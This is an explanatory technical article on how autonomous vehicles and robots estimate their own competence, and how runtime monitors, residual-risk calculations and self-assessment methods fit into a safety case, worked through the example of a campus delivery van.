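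| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | A documented safety concept and an audit | Yes, and it must anticipate ODD exits | Silent |
| French traffic code, L319-3 | Not in this article | Yes, including probable future loss of its conditions of use | Silent |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Not in the Act; left to secondary legislation | Implied by transition demands | Silent |
| China, GB 44721:2026 | Likely, since it builds on the GTR draft | Implied by detailed fallback duties | No known provision |
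| NHTSA guidance | Planned chapter, voluntary | Not settled | Not settled; competency tests work from outside |
| UL 4600 | Yes | The case must address detection of ODD departure | Possible, if the case justifies it |
| ISO 21448 | An argument that the remaining risk is acceptable | Monitoring is one possible measure | Silent |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | An assurance argument for the AI system | Depends on the safety requirements | Silent |
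| ISO/TS 5083 | Guidance on demonstrating safety | Guidance only | Silent |
| ISO 10218:2025 | No; risk assessment | Speed, position, separation and faults | Silent |
| ISO 13482 | No; risk assessment | Wrong decisions must not cause unacceptable risk | Silent |
| ISO 13849-1 | No; a performance level for each safety function | Faults in the control system | No method for a learned estimate |
| EU Machinery Regulation | No; technical file, with outside assessment of self-evolving safety components | Autonomous mobile machines must alert a supervisor to danger | Silent |

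## Deciding what a self-assessment does in the safety case

Because laws and standards neither accept nor exclude a machine's own estimate of its competence, whoever writes the safety case has to decide what the estimate is for. Suppose the campus van is 30 metres from a crossing and its software estimates a 70 per cent chance of getting through safely. The software could stop the van, log the figure for engineers to study, or show it to someone in a control room. Each use supports a different claim, and evidence that justifies one use may not justify another.

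### Four jobs for an estimate

The most demanding role for a self-assessment is as a safety function, where a low estimate triggers a fallback. The company then claims that the van slows or stops before attempting a crossing it cannot handle. To support this claim, the company has to show what share of dangerous failures the estimate flags, whether the flags come early enough for the van to brake, how often they are false alarms, and how much harm the stops themselves cause.

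An estimate can also check an assumption that the rest of the argument relies on, such as the van being inside its ODD. If engineers tested the pedestrian detector only in daylight and light rain, their results support the claim about pedestrians only while those conditions last. The company has to prove that the check closely tracks whether the assumption holds, for example that the rain reading rises soon after the rain gets heavier. It doesn't have to prove the much harder claim that the van can predict its own failures. But the check doesn't protect against failures that happen while the assumption holds.

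How much such a check misses depends on what it looks at. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, distinguish monitors that compare conditions with the ODD, monitors that look for input unlike the training data, and monitors that look for signs of error in the model's internal values or output. They tried all three on software that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. Their ODD monitor checked the aircraft's position and attitude, which stayed the same when they added fog, blur or noise to the images, so it could not detect these changes. A monitor for unfamiliar images can catch some of these cases, but models also make mistakes on images that look ordinary.

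Over months of operation, the van's estimates and the results of its runs accumulate as evidence for or against a claim, for example that it fails dangerously at no more than one crossing in 10,000. Using the estimates this way does not protect the pedestrian in front of the van today. The company has to prove that the results are determined independently of the van's own judgement, and that the record is not skewed towards crossings about which the van was confident. The record becomes skewed if the van stops whenever its estimate is low, because nobody then learns whether it would have got across.

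Finally, the estimate can inform a human supervisor. The safety case then has to claim, in part, that a supervisor who sees the warning will do the right thing in time. York's SACE guidance lists several reasons to doubt this. Hawkins and colleagues mention a finding that drivers took around 35 seconds to stabilise the steering of an autonomous car after taking over. At 20 km/h the campus van covers about 194 metres in that time. People are also poor at watching a machine that rarely needs them, lose their skills through lack of practice, and sometimes override a system that was behaving safely. So besides showing that the estimate is accurate, the company has to test the supervisor and the display together.

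One estimate can be used for several of these purposes, but the safety case should not count the resulting safeguards as independent. If a low estimate both stops the van and alerts the supervisor, neither happens when the estimate is wrongly high.

### Why a report of competence cannot support the top claim

Suppose the van reports before every crossing that it is competent, and it fails dangerously at one crossing in 10,000. A program that always printed "competent" would be right 99.99 per cent of the time and would never give a warning. The accuracy of the reports shows only that the van usually crosses safely, which the company could have learned by counting safe crossings. A report is useful if it distinguishes dangerous crossings from safe ones, and the company can establish this only by comparing reports with independently recorded results.

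Even a well-tested self-assessment is not enough to show that the van is acceptably safe on this campus. That top claim also depends on what happens after the van stops, when a part breaks, or when a storm takes it outside its ODD. In the argument pattern of Hawkins and colleagues, the claim of safety inside the defined conditions depends on showing that the developers have sufficiently mitigated every hazardous scenario and that the design satisfies a "safe operating concept", a specification of safe behaviour. A self-assessment can help mitigate a particular scenario, such as the van approaching a crossing too fast in the wet, so it belongs several levels below the top claim. If it is placed there and the estimate later turns out to be useless, a reviewer can see which hazards have lost a safeguard.

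### Deriving the monitor from the argument

The SACE guidance starts with hazards and works towards monitors, rather than starting with a number the software already produces and looking for somewhere to use it. In its sixth stage, engineers look for dangerous things the design could do even when it meets all its safety requirements. They go through the components with guide words such as "less" (the detector finds fewer objects than are present) and "erroneous but credible" (the output is wrong but believable). In one example, strong sunlight at a sharp angle to the road degrades the cameras that measure a passenger shuttle's distance from the footpath, so the shuttle may drive too close to it. The engineers can then change the design, restrict the operation or add safety requirements.

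A runtime monitor is one such design change. The engineers repeat the analysis after each change because the change may introduce new hazardous failures, so they should apply the guide words to the self-assessment too. For example, if the van's model treats wet cobbles as asphalt and the self-assessment gives an estimate of 99 per cent, that estimate is "erroneous but credible".

The fifth stage, which runs in a loop with the sixth, covers the monitor's design. Hawkins and colleagues want the monitor to be independent of the components it watches, although it may take the same inputs. They consider setting the right bounds one of the biggest difficulties and want the bounds to refer back to the safe operating concept and the hazardous scenarios. A monitor can also follow trends. If the van's estimates for the same dry junction fall slowly over three months, a sensor may be deteriorating even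 though no single estimate has crossed the threshold.

The seventh stage covers operation outside the defined conditions. It requires evidence that the system detects when it is leaving them, that it has a strategy for staying sufficiently safe outside, and that it is safe while crossing the boundary in either direction. A self-assessment that checks whether the system is inside its ODD supports the first claim. Engineers have to consider whether the system could detect the boundary too early or too late, miss it, report it wrongly, or keep a result for too long or too short a time. For example, if a van kept each result too briefly on a showery day, it could switch repeatedly between "inside" and "outside", and would then keep stopping and starting in traffic.

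The system often cannot measure the boundary directly and needs a stand-in. One car in the guidance treats its wipers switching to rapid as the sign that it has reached its rain limit. This is acceptable because the wipers switch in lighter rain than the actual limit. A competence estimate could also serve as a stand-in if the company showed that the estimate reliably drops before the van reaches its limit.

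SACE covers only the work done before deployment. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy (2023), in *Identifying Run-time Monitoring Requirements for Autonomous Systems*, address what can go wrong with the argument afterwards. They ask what could defeat each element of a finished safety case in service, including its evidence and assumptions. They write each answer as a challenge claim and specify the counter-evidence that would show that the claim is true. For each item of counter-evidence, they decide what to monitor, how to judge it and what value should trigger a review. The table gives some of their examples for a road vehicle's object detector.

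| Challenge to the safety case | What to monitor | Trigger |
|---|---|---|
| The detector performs worse than required | Missed pedestrians per 1,000 miles across the fleet | 10 per cent above the rate in the test results |
| Conditions differ from those predicted | Light levels, surfaces and colours in the camera images | Images outside the range of the tests |
| The camera drifts faster than the designers assumed | Rate of drift | Above the design assumption |
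| The software is no longer the version assessed | Version number | An unapproved version is running |

The 10 per cent margin depends on the rest of the argument. In this example the detector performed well above the safety requirement in tests, so a rate 10 per cent worse still meets the requirement but casts doubt on the tests. Reaching the trigger starts an impact assessment, which may find that the streets differ from the test streets, that the problem affects only one region, or that somebody set the trigger badly. The company then either documents a rebuttal, for example that a second type of sensor still detects the pedestrians, or acts, by lowering the speed limit or, in the extreme case, grounding the fleet.

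Hawkins and Ryan Conmy derive nine monitors, none of which is the vehicle's own estimate of its competence. Several are paperwork, such as maintenance records and bug reports. The count of missed pedestrians shows a limit of self-assessment, since a vehicle cannot count the people it failed to see. That number has to come from another sensor, a reviewer watching recorded video, or an incident report.

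The same method would give the campus van a better monitor for wet cobbles. The claim is that the van stops short of a pedestrian eight metres ahead, and an obvious challenge is that the road has less grip than the planner assumes. The van could compare how much its wheels slip in everyday braking with the slip expected from the planner's grip value. This comparison could reveal that the value is wrong, which a thousand simulations using the same value could not do.

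### Adelard's template for a monitor

Once the company knows what to monitor, it needs an argument that the monitor works. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) provide a template in a report by the safety consultancy Adelard for Dstl, the British defence research laboratory. For their example, a sensor that uses machine learning, the template has three main claims: the sensor has the required property, the guards detect when the system is about to leave its permitted envelope, and the recovery action brings it back. A side claim is that the three parts together deliver the safety property. This claim needs most of the difficult reasoning, because a good guard and a good recovery action can still fail as a pair if the guard reacts a second too late.

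The template has three types of guard. An environment guard detects surroundings in which the sensor is known to perform badly, a health guard detects signs of trouble inside the learned model, and a behaviour guard checks that inputs and outputs are within permitted ranges. Confidence measures can serve in the first two, but a measure that suits one may not suit the other. One measure is how often the model's answer stays the same after small changes to the parts of an image that matter most. It can work as a health guard, but it is no use as an environment guard because a model may give the same wrong answer to every version of an object it has never seen. Another measure is a confidence value that the network is trained to output along with its answer. This value can reveal unfamiliar surroundings, but it is not a probability, so engineers have to find a safe threshold by testing, and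 do so again whenever the model changes.

Bloomfield and colleagues keep machine learning out of the guards in their example because the guards need more assurance than the sensor. That would exclude most competence estimators. However, their list of defeaters, which are specific reasons to doubt the argument, covers the case of a learned guard whose behaviour nobody can fully verify. One remedy they suggest is to measure how often the guard is wrong and argue from its reliability rather than its correctness. The list also includes confidence measures that nobody has validated properly, guards that are too slow, and guards that intervene too readily and make the wider system unsafe. They also mention that an attacker could put the vehicle out of service with inputs designed to lower the sensor's confidence.

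### Can a machine certify itself?

More ambitiously, the machine could check its own certification while it operates. *Verifiable Self-Certifying Autonomous Systems*, a 2018 paper by Fisher, Collins and colleagues, led from the University of Liverpool, proposes an architecture for this in which a central decision-making program consults four models. The safety model contains the limits and assumptions from the original certification, and the self model describes what each component should be able to do. The other two describe the tasks and the interaction with people. Runtime monitors compare what is happening with the safety model and alert the central program to any violation.

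In the worked example, a drone must send its flight status to a ground station at least once a second. According to its self model, the antenna works if and only if the drone can both send and receive. When the antenna is damaged, a monitor infers that the drone can no longer send and therefore violates the requirement. The central program may then determine that only receiving has failed and let the drone carry on, or it may find another way to communicate or make an emergency landing.

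The monitor's conclusion doesn't follow from the self model. A broken antenna means the drone cannot send or cannot receive, so it may still be able to send. This mistake causes only a false alarm, which the central program can correct, but a similar mistake in the other direction would hide a real violation. Fisher and colleagues plan to write the first monitors by hand, because extracting them automatically from long, informal safety cases would be very complex. Somebody therefore has to check that each monitor matches the safety case and that the software implements the monitor correctly.

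The proposal is also narrower than the paper's title suggests. The paper defines certification as a decision by an independent body. It proposes that the system detect when it has left its certified limits, or is about to, and stop matters getting worse, but not that the system re-certify itself. However, it also suggests that some changes will not affect safety, and that the system could then continue if allowed.

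Whether it should be allowed to continue depends on where the evidence comes from. Suppose the company has approval to run the campus van in dry weather and light rain, and it starts to snow. The van detects the snow, estimates a 99 per cent chance of completing its round, and drives on. Nobody has grounds for believing that estimate, because all the evidence that the van's estimates are reliable comes from dry weather and light rain. The drone is different if its original safety case covered flight without incoming commands. Continuing would then be within its certified limits, and the drone would only be recognising which approved mode applies. A self-assessment can reasonably make a machine do less than its approval allows, but it cannot supply the evidence needed for doing more.

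Later work by some of the same researchers gives the machine a more modest role. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) proposes attaching monitors to individual claims in a safety case for a robot that inspects nuclear stores. If the confidence score for a claim drops below a threshold such as 0.95, the claim is reopened and reviewed. Closing it again requires new evidence, which comes from automated checks where little effort is needed and from manual modelling and review where the stakes are high. So far the researchers have implemented only the design-time part, and the runtime monitors are still planned.

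### How much risk a monitor can remove

If a self-assessment is to trigger a fallback, the company can work out how good it has to be. For example, if each approach to an occupied crossing counts as one demand on the van, and the van without a monitor fails dangerously on one demand in 10,000, it has 100 dangerous failures in a million demands. A monitor with a detection rate of 90 per cent catches 90 of these and misses 10. With a false alarm rate of 1 per cent, it also stops the van on 9,999 of the 999,900 demands that would have gone well, which brings the total to 10,089 stops. If one stop in 1,000 does harm, for instance when a cyclist runs into the back of the van, the stops cause about 10 harmful events, making about 20 with the 10 missed failures.

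In general, with p for the dangerous failure rate per demand, c for the detection rate, f for the false alarm rate and r for the chance that a fallback itself does harm:

residual risk = p(1 − c) + (pc + f(1 − p))r

For the van, p = 10⁻⁴, c = 0.9, f = 10⁻² and r = 10⁻³, which gives about 2 × 10⁻⁵. The van's risk falls fivefold, rather than the tenfold that a detection rate of 90 per cent suggests, because false alarms cause half of the remaining risk. If the van meets 100 occupied crossings a day, it will make about one needless stop a day and one justified stop every 111 days, so a supervisor will soon learn to expect alarms to be false.

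The company can turn the formula round to find the requirements for the monitor. For a target risk T, the false alarm rate must satisfy:

f ≤ (T − p(1 − c) − pcr) / ((1 − p)r)

The table gives the highest acceptable false alarm rate for the van at two targets.

| Detection rate | Target: 20 harmful events per million demands | Target: 10 per million |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | 0.49% | Out of reach |
| 90% | 0.99% | Out of reach |
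| 95% | 1.49% | 0.49% |
| 99% | 1.89% | 0.89% |
| 100% | 1.99% | 0.99% |

A tenfold reduction requires a detection rate of at least 90.1 per cent, even with no false alarms. With a false alarm rate of 1 per cent, even a perfect detector would not achieve it. These limits apply to the true rates in service, so the company needs to observe enough failures to estimate those rates. A monitor that shares the planner's errors will detect fewer failures than its designers expect.

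Improving the fallback can reduce risk as much as improving the estimate. If the van found safer places to stop, so that one stop in 10,000 did harm, the risk with the original monitor would fall to about 11 per million. Raising the detection rate alone to 99 per cent would give almost the same result. But if one stop in 100 did harm, the risk would be about 111 per million, and the van would be safer with no monitor.

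*What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (2023) observes that a neural network is safe, though it performs badly, if its monitor gives a warning for every input. This is true where ignoring the network's output does no harm, but a van that stopped at every occupied crossing would cause 1,000 harmful events per million demands, ten times as many as it would without a monitor.

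Published measures for monitors allow for this possibility. *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (2022) defines safety gain, which can be negative, as the system's safety with its monitor minus its safety without it. Residual hazard is the danger that remains compared with a perfect model, and availability cost is the loss of useful service. Dario and colleagues apply the same three measures to their runway monitors. The importance of lost availability there depends on what the aircraft does without a runway position. If a pilot lands by eye, the loss adds little risk, but it could add a lot if nobody is on board.

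A monitor can raise fewer false alarms by ignoring errors that aren't hazardous. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) uses a scenario with a stopped car ahead to test whether a monitor steps in only when a perception error is hazardous. For the campus van, failing to see a litter bin behind a fence would not be such an error. The detection rate in the formula must also refer to dangerous failures, since a monitor could catch 90 per cent of all perception errors and still miss most of the dangerous ones.

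The formula also uses a single value of r for every stop, which probably overstates the monitor's benefit. A needless stop tends to happen on an easy approach, whereas a justified one happens when the van is already in difficulty, perhaps on a slippery road with someone close behind. If one justified stop in ten did harm, the 90 detected failures would lead to 9 harmful events instead of fewer than one, and the total would rise from 20 to 29 per million. The company should therefore measure the harm from justified stops separately, in the conditions that cause them.

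## Estimating competence for a whole task

The number of dangerous failures a monitor can catch depends on how the machine estimates its competence. The most ambitious methods estimate whether it will complete its whole task to the required standard, such as whether the campus van will deliver its parcels on time without hitting anything. Some simulate the rest of the task, others check the assumptions that the software relies on, and others learn from occasions when people stepped in.

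### Tasks as Markov decision processes

Much of this work describes a task as a Markov decision process (MDP), a standard mathematical model of decisions under uncertainty. An MDP has a set of states (for the van, its position and perhaps the positions of nearby pedestrians), a set of actions, the probability of each next state after each action, and a reward for each step. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every state, and a solver is an algorithm that looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward:

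V(s) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

The discount factor γ (0 ≤ γ < 1) makes later rewards count less. In the doughnut example of Israelsen and colleagues, the truck loses 100 points for each step on the road, loses 1,000 if the gang catches it, and gains 1,000 when it reaches its destination.

The value V is an inadequate measure of competence by itself, partly because it is an average. A policy that always scores 0 has the same average as one that gains 1,000 points half the time and loses 1,000 the other half. V also depends on the scale of the rewards, and an engineer can multiply every reward by ten without changing what the truck does. Israelsen and colleagues therefore compute separate scores once the solver has produced a policy, and compare them with standards that somebody outside the system has set.

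### The five factors of machine self-confidence

Their framework, Factorized Machine Self-Confidence (FaMSeC), has five factors, each of which rates a different part of the decision-making.

| Factor | Question | Stage of development |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Does the policy lead to acceptable results? | Implemented |
| Solver quality | Is the policy as good as one from a trusted solver? | Implemented |
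| Model quality | Do the model's predictions match what the robot observes? | One version implemented |
| Alignment with the user's intent | Do the states and rewards express what the user wants? | Proposals only |
| Past experience | What do earlier runs, or the runs of similar robots, suggest? | Proposals only |

In 2022, only the first two factors had moved beyond the proposal stage. Israelsen and Ahmed (2022), in *A Factor-Based Framework for Decision-Making Competency Self-Assessment*, explain that work on those two assumed the other factors were ideal, for example that the model described the task perfectly. Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir (2024), in *Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment*, later added a measure of model quality.

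The gap in the fourth factor is serious for a safety case. Alignment depends partly on coverage, meaning whether the MDP includes everything relevant to the task, and Israelsen and colleagues know of no technique that can check this. If the van's model has no variable for the road surface, none of its scores can reflect wet cobbles before the van reaches them.

To rate a solver, engineers compare it with a trusted solver that has much more computing time. The trusted solver is too slow to run on the vehicle, so a neural network predicts how well it would have done on the task at hand. Israelsen and colleagues trained such a network on 341 randomly generated road networks. A score of 1 means that the vehicle's solver does as well as the trusted one, 0 that it does much worse, and 2 that it does much better. (Their printed formula subtracts the vehicle's average reward from the trusted solver's,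 which would give the worse solver the higher score. The reported results follow the opposite order.)

A solver that is good enough for one road network may be poor on another. In a direct comparison on a network with 13 intersections, solvers that looked between six and ten moves ahead did about equally well. On a network with 45 intersections, solvers that looked seven or ten moves ahead did far worse than one that looked 25 ahead. A solver that looked only one move ahead scored 0.83 on the larger network, beating those that looked 4 to 19 moves ahead. The latter probably lost points because they detected enough danger to make them wait.

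The outcome score depends on solver quality, but not the reverse, because outcome assessment simulates whatever policy the solver has produced. In one example, the truck has several escape routes, and a finished policy gives it a good chance of getting through. When the solver stops too early, every simulated run loses points and the outcome score falls to its minimum. The forecast is correct for that policy, but it makes the road network look too difficult when the solver actually needs more computing time. The outcome score therefore reliably indicates the task's difficulty only if the solver score is high. This matters less for a monitor that only has to stop the vehicle, because a vehicle with a bad plan should stop whatever the cause.

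### Outcome assessment step by step

Suppose the campus van has to reach the library within 300 seconds. Its software simulates the trip ten times, randomly varying the traffic and pedestrians, and records how early or late each run finishes. Eight runs finish early, by 50, 45, 40, 35, 30, 25, 20 and 15 seconds, and two finish late, by 40 and 100 seconds.

The upper partial moment, U, is the average margin by which runs beat the threshold, with late runs counted as zero. Here it is 260/10 = 26 seconds. The lower partial moment, L, is the average shortfall, with early runs counted as zero, and comes to 140/10 = 14 seconds. Israelsen and colleagues turn the ratio of U to L into a score between −1 and 1, which in its simplest form is:

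I_O = (U − L) / (U + L) = (26 − 14) / (26 + 14) = 0.3

Adding 1 to the score and halving the result puts it on a scale from 0 to 1. The rescaled score equals U/(U + L), which is 0.65 for the van.

In the doughnut simulations, the score fell as the task got harder, as it should. It was −1 on a road network where the gang was certain to catch the truck, somewhat higher where there were a few ways around the gang, and high where there were many. Each test used the best possible policy for its network, so a low score meant that the task itself was too hard.

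However, the score is not a probability of success. In the example, the van is on time in 80 per cent of runs, but its score is 0.65. If the slowest run had been 400 seconds late instead of 100, the score would have dropped to 0.37, although the van would have been on time in the same share of runs. The score can also be misleadingly high. Israelsen and colleagues give a case where half the runs beat the threshold by 25 points and half miss it by 5. The score is 0.83 on the 0–1 scale, although the task fails half the time.

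A safety case usually needs the probability itself. One version of the method provides this by ignoring the size of the margins and comparing the shares of runs above and below the threshold. The van's ratio is then 0.8 to 0.2, which gives a score of 0.8 on the 0–1 scale. Averaging margins makes sense for lateness, where ten minutes is worse than one, but less sense for collisions, because somebody first has to decide how many seconds of lateness a collision is worth. Israelsen and colleagues also mention a technique by Guyer and Dietterich that gives a calibrated probability that the total reward will fall within a chosen range.

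The number of simulated runs also limits what the estimate can show. If none of ten runs fails, the score is perfect, but the true failure rate could still be as high as 26 per cent at 95 per cent confidence, even with a flawless simulator. If a van fails dangerously at one crossing in 10,000, only about one in a thousand batches of ten simulated crossings would include a failure. Ten runs are therefore too few to show that a crossing is safe enough, although they can reveal that a road is blocked.

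### Reassessing when something unexpected happens

An estimate made before departure can be out of date within minutes. Repeating the simulation every second would keep it current but take far too much computing. *Dynamic Competency Self-Assessment for Autonomous Agents* (Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir, 2023) proposes a compromise called event-triggered assessment, in which a check that needs little computing runs all the time and starts the simulation again only when something surprising happens.

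The cheap check uses the surprise index. For an observation e and a predicted probability distribution p, the index is the total probability of all outcomes less likely than e:

SI(e) = ∫ p(x) dx, over all x where p(x) < p(e)

The index runs from 0 (most surprising) to 1 (least surprising). For example, the van's model might predict that after ten seconds the van will be 50 metres along the road, with a normal distribution and a standard deviation of one metre. If the van is at 49 metres, the index is 0.32. At 48 metres it is 0.046, because 4.6 per cent of the distribution lies further from the prediction.

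The whole procedure has four steps:

1. Before the task, the software simulates it, stores the predicted distribution of states for each moment, and reports an outcome score.
2. During the task, it compares each measurement with the stored prediction for that moment. If it monitors several quantities, it takes the lowest surprise index among them.
3. If this value is at or below a threshold, the software simulates the rest of the task from the current state, replaces the stored predictions and reports a new outcome score.
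4. If the value is above the threshold, the robot carries on with the old score.

Even a perfectly accurate model would breach a threshold of 0.05 at 5 per cent of checks for each quantity. With three independent quantities and one check a second, it would trigger a needless reassessment about every seven seconds. A wider predicted distribution reduces these false triggers but also hides real problems. In some experiments, Conlon and colleagues kept the predicted spread at one metre or more. With a threshold of 0.1, the robot then had to be more than 1.6 metres from its predicted position before the check responded. An error of that size could put the campus van on the footpath instead of the road.

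The choice of what to monitor also affects how early the warning comes. In the 2023 paper, Conlon and colleagues simulated a robot that delivered supplies across a grid with craters and dust zones. The check compared the number of obstacles the robot could see with the number on its map, so it could trigger a reassessment before the robot reached them. When obstacles moved during the task, a robot that reassessed and could switch to another destination made significantly more deliveries in 100 attempts per condition than one that assessed itself only at the start. The two did equally well when the obstacles stayed still. The 2024 experiments monitored position instead, which deviates from the prediction only after the robot has run into difficulty.

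### The experiments with a Clearpath Jackal

In their 2024 experiments, Conlon and colleagues used a Clearpath Jackal, a small wheeled research robot, and a simulated copy of it. Both drove in a 4 by 10 metre area and could follow waypoints and stop, but could not steer around obstacles. The first experiment tested the low-computation check under three conditions, with 20 episodes per condition in simulation and 20 on the real robot. In the first condition, the robot's model included a patch of rough ground, made of sandbags in the live trials. In the second, the model omitted the patch. In the third, an unexpected obstacle blocked the path, a wall in simulation and a cardboard box in the laboratory. The average surprise index was significantly lower in the second and third conditions, where the model was wrong, both in simulation and on the real robot.

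The second experiment took place only in simulation. The robot met rough ground and then a wall, neither of which was in its initial model, and the researchers tried seven thresholds from 0 to 1. Each full assessment used ten simulated runs, or rollouts, to estimate whether the robot would reach its goal within 60 seconds of driving. Higher thresholds triggered more assessments. They were also correlated with smaller errors in the outcome score (−0.75) and a larger share of time spent on assessment (0.86).

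"Error" here means the difference between the occasionally updated score and one that the same simulator recalculated at every step. The experiment therefore measures how well occasional reassessment matches constant reassessment, but not how often the robot reached its goal when the score was high. A mistake in the simulator would affect both scores equally, so it would not show up as an error.

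Conlon and colleagues found that a threshold close to zero balanced error and computing time well. They suggest that a Mars rover might need a more sensitive threshold than a food delivery robot in San Francisco, where needless reassessments would cause delays. But a delivery robot drives among people, so a late warning could do much more harm than a delay.

### What 46 seconds means for a moving vehicle

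The quick check took 0.003 seconds on average, and the full assessment took 46.17 seconds on a desktop computer with a graphics card. At 20 km/h, the campus van travels less than two centimetres during the quick check but about 257 metres during the full assessment, so it passes the crossing that prompted the assessment long before the new score arrives.

The 60-second limit in the experiment did not include assessment time. A robot could therefore drive for 50 seconds, spend another 92 seconds on two assessments, and still count as on time. If the ten rollouts ran one after another, spreading them over ten processors would at best cut the delay per assessment to just under five seconds. The van would still travel about 26 metres in that time.

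At these speeds, the full assessment cannot be the safety function that stops the van before a crossing. The check that takes less computation might trigger a stop or a lower speed, while the full assessment is used to decide whether the van should continue afterwards. The safety case would then need separate detection and false alarm rates for the first check. The interval between checks also matters, because the experiments ran one check a second and the van travels 5.6 metres in that time.

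Ten runs of a live demonstration went roughly as follows. A box appeared in front of the Jackal robot, which stopped, reassessed itself and reported "very bad confidence". The supervisor, played by the paper's first author, steered it around the box. After another assessment, the robot reported "very good confidence" and finished the route.

The new score was useful because the robot had added the box to its model before it simulated the rest of the route. The van would not automatically correct its model in this way on wet cobbles. When the van brakes, it slows down less than its model predicts, and the surprise index falls. But if the software then simulates the remaining crossings with the same wrong grip value, the new score will be as high as the old one. A safety case should therefore not let a high score after reassessment cancel the alarm unless the model has been corrected or somebody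 has explained the surprise.

### Tracking the software's assumptions

*Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment Using Assumption-Alignment Tracking* (Cao, Gautam and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that starts from the assumptions behind each of the robot's algorithms instead of simulating the task. For example, a path planner may assume that obstacles stay still, and a controller may assume that the robot moves straight when both wheels turn at the same speed. Engineers write alignment checkers to test these assumptions while the robot operates, and progress checkers to measure things like average speed or the share of the distance covered.

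The robot then compares its current readings with those from earlier runs and finds the most similar moments. For each of these, it knows how much longer the rest of the task took than the planner had expected. If t is the time elapsed, C the planner's estimate of the time remaining and η the ratio of actual to expected time in an earlier run, the prediction is:

total time = t + C × η

If the van has been driving for 100 seconds and the planner expects another 200, multiplying those 200 seconds by the ratios from five similar moments (1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.6 and 2.0) gives predicted totals of 300, 320, 340, 420 and 500 seconds. Three of the five totals are within a 400-second limit, so with equal weights the estimated chance of success is 60 per cent. In practice, closer matches get more weight.

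Cao and colleagues tested the method on a simulated robot looking for its charger, a simulated robot in a grid maze, and a real Sawyer robot arm that had to arrange nine blocks within 300 seconds. For the arm, they trained the predictor on 30 runs and tested it on another 30, with ten normal runs and 20 with altered camera settings in each set. In all three cases, the method distinguished well between successes and failures by the halfway point. The alignment checkers were especially useful early, when there was little progress to measure.

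Other tests show where the method fails. In the charger task, training had included robots that drifted sideways by up to 2 units on the simulator's scale. When the researchers raised the drift to 4.5 partway through a run, the robot drove in circles. The checkers detected the broken assumptions, but the predictor kept forecasting success for a long time because it had no similar run to compare with. In a test with the arm, a person moved each block just before the arm could grasp it. The checker for moving objects did not work properly, so the predictor that used only alignment checkers still expected success. The progress checkers revealed the problem after 30 to 40 seconds.

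The method also takes a lot of work. In the charger task, the self-assessment needed more than 2,700 lines of code, compared with about 1,100 for the driving software. Some of this may be avoidable, since every subset of checkers that Cao and colleagues tried distinguished well between success and failure once a tenth of the mission was over. But they tested only a few kinds of disturbance, and a checker that seems redundant in those tests might be the only one to detect a different problem.

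Failures are also harder to collect for a van than for a robot arm. The predictor learns from failed runs, which in these studies were mostly runs that ran out of time. The company can't let its van hit pedestrians, so it would have to use simulated collisions, staged tests with dummies, or near misses. It would then have to argue in its safety case that these resemble real failures closely enough.

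### Learning how much autonomy to use

Connor Basich, Shlomo Zilberstein and others have developed competence-aware systems, in which the robot learns from experience, including feedback from people, how much to do without human help. According to Israelsen and colleagues, this work extends the states of the MDP so that the robot can distinguish normal from abnormal conditions and choose a level of autonomy for each.

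The campus van might be able to cross a junction alone, ask an operator for approval first, or hand over control. If operators often refuse approval at the junction beside the school in the afternoon, the van learns to keep asking there. If they nearly always approve a quiet junction by the library, it learns to cross without asking. The van learns directly which level of autonomy to use, so it doesn't need a separate threshold for action, as it would with an outcome score. Israelsen and colleagues point out that the method improves performance on a particular task and is not meant to report competence across a range of tasks.

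The evidence for such a system depends heavily on the operators. An approval shows that an operator thought a crossing looked safe, and a hundred approvals in a row reveal very little about a failure that happens once in 10,000 crossings. An operator who approves by habit would also teach the van to stop asking for approval. Approvals should therefore not raise the van's autonomy above the level that the safety case already supports.

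### The methods on wet cobbles

The methods in this section differ most clearly when the world changes in a way the designers overlooked. The table applies them to the campus van, whose planner and simulator both treat wet cobbles as asphalt.

| Method | What it needs | What happens on wet cobbles |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome assessment | A realistic simulator, a policy to simulate and a standard for success | The score stays high because the simulated van has too much grip |
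| Event-triggered assessment | Stored predictions with a realistic spread, and accurate measurements | The check may respond once the van brakes, but a new simulation repeats the error |
| Assumption-alignment tracking | A list of assumptions, a working checker for each, and earlier runs that include failures | The estimate falls only if somebody wrote a grip checker and the earlier runs included slippery roads |
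| Competence-aware systems | Repeated experience and careful human feedback | The van becomes more cautious only after people have intervened in similar conditions, and only if it can recognise those conditions |

For this hazard, the wheel-slip monitor would be simpler than any of these methods and easier to test. Whole-task estimates are more useful where many small difficulties add up, as on a long route with several awkward junctions and a tight deadline.

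They also depend on the robot perceiving its surroundings correctly, which Israelsen and colleagues largely assume in their framework. In the live Jackal trials, motion-capture cameras supplied the robot's position, and printed markers identified the obstacles. A van on a public road has to determine both from its own sensors, and if it fails to detect a pedestrian, the pedestrian will be missing from every simulated run.

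## Estimating the reliability of perception and learned control

Because whole-task estimates depend on correct perception, engineers also have the system estimate, many times a second, how reliable a single component is, such as the campus van's pedestrian detector or steering network. These estimates need far less computing than a simulation of the whole task, so they can arrive in time to trigger a stop. But every method has errors it cannot detect, and a safety case has to cover those another way.

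### Ensembles

An ensemble is a group of networks trained for the same task from different random starting points. All of them receive the same camera image, and software measures how much their answers differ. Suppose five networks estimate the distance from the campus van to a pedestrian. If they give 7.9, 8.0, 8.1, 8.2 and 8.3 metres, the standard deviation is 0.16 metres and the van can plan its braking around the average. If they give 5, 6, 8, 9 and 12 metres, the average is almost the same, but the standard deviation is 2.7 metres and the van should slow down. Networks tend to agree where they had plenty of training data, so disagreement mostly indicates a lack of knowledge (epistemic uncertainty) rather than randomness in the world.

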